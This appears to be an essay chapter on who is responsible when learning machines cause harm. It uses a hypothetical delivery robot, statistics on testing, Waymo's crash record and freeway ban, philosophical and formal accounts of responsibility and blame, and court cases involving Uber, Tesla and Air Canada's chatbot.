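A developer whose policy drives 10 million km in testing without causing serious harm can be fairly confident that it causes no more than about 3 serious harms per 10 million km. A fleet that drives 100 million km a year could therefore still average up to about 30 serious harms a year. If the average were 30, the number in any one year would usually be between 20 and 41. The true average may also be much lower. A policy that averages one serious harm a year across the fleet would pass the same test about 90% of the time.

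To lower the bound to 3 harms a year, the developer would have to drive 100 million km without a serious harm, which is as far as the whole fleet drives in a year. Even 10 million km would take a delivery robot 1.25 million hours at 8 km/h. A fleet the size of Starship's, with 2,700 robots each driving eight hours a day, could do it in about two months, but a new company with ten robots would need more than forty years.

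The developer can therefore limit the total number of cases without being able to predict any one of them. The operating company could set aside money in January for thirty claims and still not know which pavement to avoid on a given day.

Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, this is "not a guarantee" against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that it is no guarantee, but the manufacturer of his exploding candle had none either. It may have known that one candle in a million explodes, without knowing which one, and Matthias still holds it responsible. If control required a guarantee, the makers of ordinary machines would never have had control, so they could not have lost it by building machines that learn.

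He could reply that a candle that explodes violates its specification, whereas errors are a normal part of how a learning machine works. But a specification can include a maximum rate of harm. A developer that promises at most 3 serious harms per 10 million km and delivers a policy that causes 9 has broken its promise, although no single collision would prove it.

The calculation assumes that the test streets resemble the streets where the robots will work and that the policy stays the same. Both assumptions are easy to get wrong.

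### What developers can do

Simulation is the cheapest way to add test distance, but it provides evidence only about situations that the simulator includes. The hypothetical developer left parked vans out of its simulator, so it could have simulated a billion kilometres without a collision behind a van.

A developer can also keep its machines away from situations it has not tested. Engineers call the conditions in which a machine is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. A rule proposed by California's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2025) would require manufacturers to name this domain and certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. A later draft (California DMV, 2025) adds qualification and training requirements for people who assist the vehicles remotely. Sierra Daily News reports that California's updated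 regulations also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles during an incident, and that vehicles already inside must leave.

After release, the developer can monitor its machines and correct a fault by sending new software to all of them. This works only if somebody notices the fault, which is fairly likely with a delivery robot because it has cameras and the people it hits can complain.

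These measures can prevent harm in whole kinds of situation, even though people cannot use them to predict what a particular machine will do next. For example, a robot that cannot enter a street will not hit anyone there, however strange its policy is.

Many useful machines, such as Milo, the robot guide dog, do not keep learning after release, contrary to Matthias's prediction. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, checks each software release against approval guidelines before using it. It also prepares a safety case, a formal argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

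Freezing the policy weakens Matthias's argument considerably, but less so if the developer keeps releasing new versions. Suppose a fleet that drives 100 million km a year gets a new policy every month. Each version then drives about 8.3 million km, which is less than the original 10 million km test. The fleet's record covers a series of policies, so the developer needs some other reason to think that the newest is as safe as the rest. Still, someone decides whether to release each version, whereas nobody made that decision about each change that Matthias's elevator made to itself.

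### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer crashes. The difference varied a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
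| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |

If these rates hold, the cars will be in about 67 injury crashes over the next 100 million miles, and roughly half will be front-to-rear collisions. Waymo can plan for these crashes, although nobody can say where any of them will happen.

The human injury-crash rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The human rate covers all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the comparison does not establish that the cars do better than a careful person.

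The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study that found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that was 68% below the human rate, though the cars did worse than people in Austin.

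Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company had its most public trouble. According to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after they drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times. It had paused freeway rides in May, and it resumed them later in the year.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", because earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered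 them, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and the episodes were largely isolated.

None of these reports establishes whether a learned policy, a map or a hand-written rule sent the cars into the closures. But the sequence shows how quickly a surprise becomes a known kind of harm. Nobody could have predicted that three cars would enter that closure on that day, but Waymo had already recalled its cars because of the same kind of mistake. If one of the three had hit a road worker, the company could not have argued that such an accident was unforeseeable. It might have argued that it had good reason to think its correction worked, and investigators could have checked that claim against its tests.

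The low crash rate on city streets did not prevent the ban, nor should it have, because an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. The DMV also did not need to understand the software to control the risk. It could set requirements for particular kinds of situation, and it now wants proof that the cars can reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

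### Meaningful human control

Banning a machine from a road is a crude form of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe a finer form that people could have over a machine while it works, even if they are not steering it. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since she may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

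The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false.

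In one example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work well, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program was responding to the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a delivery robot that avoids only the pedestrians it can see might do well in tests where no pedestrians are hidden from it.

The reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers rather than to the machine's operator. They can also be bad, so a weapon under meaningful human control could still serve an illegal purpose.

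Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame her or react to her in other ways because of those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to predict each movement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control without a supervisor if it ran in its own lane, with signs it could read and few surprises. They doubt that such control is possible for many systems that can reprogram themselves, because the changes may not reflect anyone's reasons. This concern is another reason to freeze a learned policy.

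### A supervisor with twelve robots

The delivery robot fails the tracking condition at blind gaps. The reason that matters most there is that someone may be on the other side. A system that tracked this reason would slow down when its view was blocked, but the robot went round the van at full speed.

The supervisor can't make up for this in practice, though she could in principle, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the condition to the whole system of people and machines. At five miles per hour, the robot covers about 2.2 metres a second, so she would have perhaps two seconds to notice the danger and press the button. If she divides her attention evenly among twelve robots, the chance that she is watching the right one when it turns is 1 in 12. With four robots, it would still be only 1 in 4. When one robot is stuck on a kerb and needs all her attention, she can't watch any of the others.

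She could do much more if each robot stopped at blind gaps and requested instructions from her. If each of the twelve robots did this twice an hour and each request took her a minute, she would be busy for 24 minutes an hour and could answer most requests quickly. She could then help the system to track the danger while still overseeing all twelve robots.

She does not satisfy the tracing condition either. She probably understands that people would blame her for a collision, but she has no way to learn how the policy behaves at blocked pavements, because nobody at either company had seen the manoeuvre. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also require that the person be able to fulfil her role, which she cannot do because nobody can watch twelve screens at once.

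However, the condition needs only one suitable person, who could be someone else. On the 2018 wording, the developer's head of testing seems to qualify, because she could have found out what the robot does behind vans, even though she did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's later wording requires sufficient knowledge, which she may have lacked. The earlier wording seems better, because under the later one a developer could prevent harm from being traced to it by testing less.

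Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them act as they should, and that designers must make this check possible. For example, a pilot should find out before a flight whether he can override the collision-avoidance system. If the supervisor asked on her first day whether she could stop a robot in time, an honest answer would be no. The managers who gave her twelve screens should have asked the same question before she arrived.

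### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think philosophers should spend less time looking for missing blame and more time on missing control. In their later paper, they argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent because it requires blame to be both fitting and impossible. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible.

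Himmelreich's definition avoids this argument, since it requires only that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a machine that cannot understand moral reasons should be compared to a young child, whom nobody blames, rather than to an adult. But if a company sent a six-year-old to deliver lunches by bicycle and he hit someone, people would blame the company. The comparison therefore works better as a reason to examine the responsibility of whoever sent the machine out, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also recommend.

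In their terms, a machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A delivery robot lacks this ability, but its designers can make it imitate moral control, for example by having it slow down where a considerate person would. The robot has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. The gap can exist for years before anyone is hurt. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person.

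Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap:

- **Moral agency.** Make the machine able to respond to moral reasons itself, which nobody can do for a delivery robot.
- **Meaningful human control.** Let the robot stop at blind gaps and ask the supervisor.
- **Safety engineering.** Cap the robot's speed near parked vehicles, or give it a soft bumper to make collisions less harmful.
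- **Social control.** Change where and when the robot may operate, as the DMV did with Waymo's cars.

Looking for control gaps is more useful to an engineer than debating blame, and it can be done before anyone is hurt. It is less successful as a replacement for that debate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a machine's control gap will be due to a failure by the people who design, make or regulate it, and that those people are in principle to blame. But the amount of testing needed to rule out harm suggests that a gap can exist without any such failure.

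Suppose the acceptable limit is one serious injury per 100 million km, and the delivery robot's policy causes ten. The policy has a large control gap, but it still has a chance of e^(−1), or about 37%, of completing 10 million km of tests without a serious injury. To be 95% confident that the policy was within the limit, the developer would need 300 million km of tests without a serious injury. If that much testing is more than anyone can reasonably demand, the developer may have released a dangerous policy without doing anything wrong, which is close to the situation Matthias described.

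A fleet driving 100 million km a year under this policy, however, would seriously injure about three people in the first four months. If the policy met the limit, the chance of three or more serious injuries in that time would be about 0.5%, so those injuries would be strong evidence of a control gap. The developer could no longer plead ignorance if it left the policy unchanged and a fourth person was hurt.

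## How to divide responsibility among many contributors

Dozens of people may have worked on the delivery robot's policy, and managers at another company decided where to send the robot. Even if investigators find that something went wrong, each person can say that she contributed little and that somebody else should have caught the mistake. This is the problem of many hands, which AIhub credits to Dennis Thompson. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* lists engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users among the people involved in a modern AI system. It attributes responsibility gaps to fragmented institutions, not to the question of whether machines are agents.

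Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap in AI is one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agent the machine is. An extended abstract from 2024 lists three possibilities. If the machine is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, people should think of it as they think of a responsible collective, such as a company. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the gap is the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda thinks AI does add some new things for people to be responsible for, namely huge databases and the criteria used in training. AI systems are also more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

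The delivery robot is not a moral agent, so on this view its case is one of many hands. That describes much of the case well, but it leaves out the difficulty of foreseeing what the robot will do. An inventor who trains a robot alone, sends it out herself and watches it closely has nobody to share responsibility with, and she might still be unable to foresee what it does. Matthias's argument would apply to her as much as to a large company.

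### When a company is responsible and its members are not

One response to the problem of many hands is to hold the whole organisation responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm.

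List argues that a company can itself be responsible if it meets three conditions. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments, it must have reasonable access to the relevant information, and it must control what it does. A company with a safety committee, test reports and a board that can withdraw its robots could meet all three, unlike a crowd of pedestrians that stampedes by freak accident.

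The company's members may meanwhile have excuses. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* reports three that Pettit gives: they may be blamelessly ignorant of the harm, reasonably believe that they would make no difference to it, or be under pressure to act. The group's decision may not even be one that any member supports. List shows this with a court of three judges, and the same thing could happen at the operating company. Suppose it sends robots to a street only if the pavement is wide enough, the supervisors can cope and the tests cover the conditions there. Three managers vote on each question:

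| | Wide enough? | Supervisors can cope? | Tests cover it? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | Stay out |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | Stay out |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | Stay out |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stay out |

If the company follows the majority on each question and then applies its rule, it sends the robots, even though every manager thinks it should not. List points out that no democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions can always follow the majority on each one.

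The example shows how a decision can belong to the company and to none of its managers. It is less convincing as proof that the managers are innocent, since each of them thought the street was unsuitable and could have said so before the robots went out. List accepts that individuals can be responsible for roles they knowingly and voluntarily play in carrying out a decision, authorising it or designing the organisation, so whoever designed this voting procedure may be responsible too. The company would bear responsibility that none of its members bears only if the members also had excuses like those Pettit describes.

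In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) extends the comparison to machines. Companies and AI systems are both nonhuman and pursue goals, and he suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not also meet his three conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability for the owner or operator.

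The delivery robot can't judge whether its choices are right or wrong, so someone would have to represent it. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that transferring responsibility to a representative fills a gap only by applying norms of group responsibility that people can justify independently, so AI needs no special rule. This seems right for the broken wrist, because the natural representative is the operating company, which people can already hold responsible if it meets List's conditions.

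Group responsibility also has limits. The ferry company was careless, but an operating company that tested and staffed carefully is no more at fault than its managers are. Taylor also finds collective responsibility of limited use in filling the responsibility gap, because the existing models either do not apply or do not remove the problems caused by having nobody responsible.

The developer, the operating company and the city that licensed the robots also don't form a group agent, because they share no board or decision procedure. *Find the Gap* similarly argues that remedies which depend on a group's collective identity fit autonomous systems poorly, because many diverse organisations deploy them. Dividing responsibility between separate organisations requires another method.

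### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for how responsible each party is. They begin with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters decided the result, because the candidate would have lost without that vote. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but any of them would have done so if five other voters had switched sides. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as

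1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's act makes the difference. Each voter's degree is therefore 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide. Someone whose act was not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

In the delivery robot case, suppose the pedestrian needed two more seconds to get out of the way, and three parties each omitted a safeguard that would have given the pedestrian one more second. The developer could have trained the robot to slow down near parked vans, the operating company could have set a lower speed limit, and the city could have required a warning chime. Any two of these would have prevented the injury. The developer's safeguard would not have prevented it alone, but it would have if one of the other parties had also acted. So k is 1 and the developer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The company and the city each have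 the same degree.

These degrees add up to 1.5. They would add up to something else if the pedestrian had needed more time or less:

| Safeguards needed | Other changes needed (k) | Each party's degree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, because each measures how close a party came to deciding the outcome, and several parties can be equally close. They differ from the percentages of fault that juries set, which are shares of a whole.

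The measure also reproduces the problem of many hands. Suppose the developer would have added its safeguard only if ten engineers had all asked for it, and none did. One engineer's silence would have made the difference only if the nine others had asked and either the company or the city had acted. Those ten changes make her degree of responsibility 1/11, while the developer's is still 1/2 if investigators treat it as a single party. An organisation can therefore make each employee's degree as small as it likes by requiring more people to sign off.

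### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the party believed before acting. If the developer gave the dangerous situation a 2% chance and expected no injury otherwise, its blame for leaving out the safeguard is

0.02 × 1/2 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01.

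The developer's causal responsibility is substantial because the situation did arise, but its blame is close to zero because it thought the situation very unlikely. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

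A developer that never thought about parked vans would have no blame by this calculation, which would reward it for not thinking. Chockler and Halpern therefore let people calculate blame from the beliefs a party should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero on his actual beliefs but high on the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. If competent testing would have led the developer to expect the dangerous situation with 40% probability, its blame would be 0.2, but the formula doesn't specify how much testing counts as competent.

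The developer's blame also depends on whether the harm in question is an injury by one particular robot or by any of the robots it sold. Suppose the 2% applies to one robot over a year, and the developer sells 100 robots that face the risk independently. The chance that at least one of them encounters the situation that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the same three safeguards are missing everywhere, the developer's blame for somebody being injured in this way is about 0.43, compared with 0.01 for an injury by a particular robot. The larger figure seems more relevant when the developer decides what to put in its simulator, because that decision affects every robot.

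Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" does not measure blameworthiness, so a low degree does not mean that someone behaved well. If a man loads one bullet into a gun with fifty chambers, spins it and fires at a stranger for fun, his degree of blame for the death is only 0.02. Most people would find him monstrous, because he had no good reason to take the risk. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and possible alternative actions, and that both seem necessary for moral questions.

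Expecting others not to act can also reduce a person's blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers people who fish from a shared stock that will collapse if they all take too much. Someone who expects very few of the others to limit their catch bears little blame, because limiting her own would probably achieve nothing. If the developer, the company and the city each expect the others to do nothing, each can likewise say that its own safeguard would have been useless. All three may be right, yet together they could easily have prevented the injury.

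### Shares that add up

One way to deal with this is to assess the group's blame first and then divide it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) does this with the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the gains or costs of joint projects. In the delivery case, we list every order in which the parties could add their safeguards one at a time. Each party's share of the blame is the fraction of those orders in which its safeguard is the first to make the injury preventable. If any two of the three safeguards would be enough, each party's share is 1/3.

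The shares always add up to the group's total, and they can show differences between the parties that the degrees do not. Suppose the developer's safeguard would have prevented the injury when combined with either the company's or the city's, but those two would not have been enough together. All three parties still have a degree of 1/2, since each one's safeguard needed one other to prevent the injury. But the developer completes a sufficient pair in four of the six orders, and the others do so in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the same criticism of Chockler and Halpern's measure, using a three-player case in which one player belongs to both of the responsible pairs.

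Shapley shares have a drawback too, since they violate a condition on how blame should vary with participation. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes another method, average participation, which satisfies that condition, but its shares need not add up to the total. The choice of method depends on the purpose. Shares that add up are convenient for dividing a bill, but a safety engineer may prefer the degrees, which do not fall merely because somebody else could also have prevented the accident.

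Even a bill does not always follow the shares, since American courts may hold wrongdoers jointly and severally liable, as Chockler and Halpern note.

### Gaps and diffusion in a chain of decisions

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it no matter what everyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if the outcome occurs and nobody meets this test, and diffusion if more than one person does. Diffusion can lead each person to leave the problem to the others.

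One of their examples is a dance competition in which a team must send a man and a woman in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles choose costumes separately and arrive in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first and the men see her choice, either man can match it, and both are responsible if neither does. If the men choose first and Ann sees their choices, she can match one of them, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

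Having people decide in sequence does not always make someone responsible. In many American states, a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner was innocent, nobody is responsible for the execution under this test.

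The three missing safeguards have the same structure. Even if the developer decides first, the company second and the city last, each knowing the earlier decisions, none of them can guarantee safety if the other two do nothing. There is therefore a responsibility gap under Jiang and Naumov's test, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each party a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The two accounts differ only on how much control responsibility requires. Requiring the ability to guarantee safety seems too strict, because it would excuse every member of any group whose cooperation was necessary.

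The test is more useful for designing an approval process. If the city's inspector decides last and can keep the robots off the street, she can guarantee that they injure nobody there, which closes the responsibility gap. If five officials each have that power, responsibility is diffused among them instead. Giving the power to one person avoids both problems, though it would be unfair to her if she never saw the robots' test results.

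Jiang and Naumov also proved that checking a process for these faults is hard in general. They describe a process with a logical formula, which can be far shorter than a table of every combination of choices. Checking that the process never has diffusion is complete for a class of problems called Π₂, and checking that it never has a gap is complete for Π₃, which computer scientists believe is harder. Unexpectedly, checking for both at once is only Π₂-complete. If widely held beliefs about computation are correct, no method can do any of these checks quickly for every large process, but a chain of three organisations is small enough to check by hand.

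### How agents restrict each other's movements

These methods treat a decision as a choice among a few options. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) instead measures causal responsibility when people and machines move through the same space. Under this measure, an agent is causally responsible for another's path to the extent that it leaves the other with fewer feasible moves. In the paper's simulations, each agent on a grid has 17 possible actions: it can stay still or move in one of four directions at one of four speeds.

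Suppose the pedestrian would have ten feasible moves if the robot stayed still, but has six when it comes round the van. The robot's score is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. Now suppose a cyclist is also blocking the same four moves. If only one of them had stayed still, the other would still have blocked all four, so each scores zero. To account for such cases, George and colleagues also calculate a score for groups. If both had stayed still, the pedestrian would have had all ten moves, so together they score 0.4.

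They then rank agents in tiers, starting with those that restrict someone alone or as part of a necessary group, then those whose influence depends on others. In their example of a robot crossing a stream of pedestrians, they find that the robot restricts every pedestrian, some by itself and others only in combination with another pedestrian.

The score depends on what people expect each agent to do. George and colleagues use staying still as the standard for everyone, so a pedestrian walking normally can count as restricting a robot. The score also covers only the agents on the pavement. It could help investigators establish whether the robot left the pedestrian no room, but not whether the developer or the operating company should have prevented this.

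### What the numbers leave out

A causal measure is not enough to divide responsibility. If the customer had not ordered lunch, the robot would not have been on that street. That change alone would have prevented the harm, so her degree of responsibility is 1. This is twice the developer's, although she did nothing wrong and had no duty to make the robot safe.

The calculation can include duties, but only if whoever builds the model adds them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. If a hospital assigns one of its 100 doctors to a patient and nobody treats him, the refined definition counts only the assigned doctor's failure as a cause, because the other 99 would not normally have treated him. Halpern recognises that this gives the model's builder a lot of freedom, since a different view of what is normal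 can change who counts as a cause.

Du and Chen (2026) separate duty from causation in *Audita*. Their system stores signed messages between people, programs and robots in a record that nobody can secretly alter, and it uses Chockler and Halpern's degrees to assess each party's causal role. It then reports which duties each party had, whether the party breached them, whether the breach made a difference and what harm resulted. For example, it can show that a supervisor broke a rule but that following it would have changed nothing.

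This is a better way to present the numbers, and Du and Chen intend it to inform human judgment, not replace it. But their system can find a party culpable only for breaching a duty that someone registered. If the operating company registers a duty for the supervisor to watch all twelve robots but none for managers to limit the number, the system can find her culpable for the collision but not the managers. A staffing decision made in a meeting may also not appear in the record.

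These measures also leave out who benefits. If the developer, the operating company and the city each have a share of 1/3, dividing the pedestrian's $60,000 in losses by those shares would cost each of them $20,000. But the two companies expected to profit from the robots, while the city may have earned nothing from them, which is a reason to charge the city less.

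## How courts and legislatures have assigned liability

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a death between a driver and a carmaker, 67% to 33%, without using any of these formulas. Under existing law, someone is usually liable when a machine causes harm. Alexander and colleagues report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, not persons. When an object does damage, courts either trace the damage to a person or company, or call it an "act of God" for which nobody is liable. If the law had a responsibility gap, courts would attribute a growing number of harms to acts of God, but they have not done so in any of the leading cases. These cases are limited evidence about learned policies, however, because people had chosen most of the behaviour in dispute.

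### Two fatal crashes

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. From 45 miles per hour, the software's maximum braking could have stopped the car in about 29 metres, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold.

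The car didn't brake, because the software never predicted that Herzberg would cross its path until it was too late. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between the two |
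| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object, although she had been walking steadily across the road. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

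Developers usually train the software that labels objects, so a learned component may have produced the changing labels. But Uber's engineers decided what the car would do when a label changed and when it would hold off braking. They could have foreseen the danger in both decisions, which Uber changed after the crash, so Matthias's argument hardly applies here.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the Tesla crash, which happened in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 miles per hour, although Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and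 hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it gave no warning and did not brake. Tesla uses trained neural networks to recognise objects, and they seem to have worked here. The plaintiffs complained about missing features, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. People at Tesla decided whether to include these features, so this case too is mainly about ordinary design.

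### Who pays

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no court decided what Uber owed them. McGee also settled, and the plaintiffs then took Tesla to trial.

*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's argument that only the driver, McGee, was responsible. McGee conceded that he had driven unsafely, but Bloom said this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims and let a jury hear the rest.

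The jury valued the losses at $129 million, $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. It found Tesla 33% responsible, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or at least reduce it. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which is more than the jury awarded, but Tesla argued that the limit should be based on its own share of the compensation. It also argued that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share.

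| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded them | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

A court upheld the full verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), so the $243 million award is not final.

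In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if they have to pay when reckless drivers misuse them. It adds that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. That risk is real, and Uber's engineers held back the brakes for a similar reason. These arguments are weaker against the complaint about where Autopilot could be used. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a two-lane county road.

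Who the victims were also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If McGee himself had sued, a finding that he was 67% responsible would have left him with nothing in most states. As a bystander, the pedestrian with the broken wrist is in a stronger position.

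But dividing responsibility can leave a bystander without full compensation even when it is clear who was responsible. The judgment required Tesla to pay only its own share of the compensation. McGee's share was $86.43 million, which few drivers could pay. Suppose a jury finds the delivery robot's developer 50% responsible for the pedestrian's $60,000 in losses, the operating company 40% and the driver of the parked van 10%. If each owes only its own share and nobody can trace the van, she loses $6,000. This loss results from the rule about who bears the risk of a missing defendant, regardless of how the robot learned.

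### A chatbot and its owner

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

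British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the suggestion remarkable and rejected it. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

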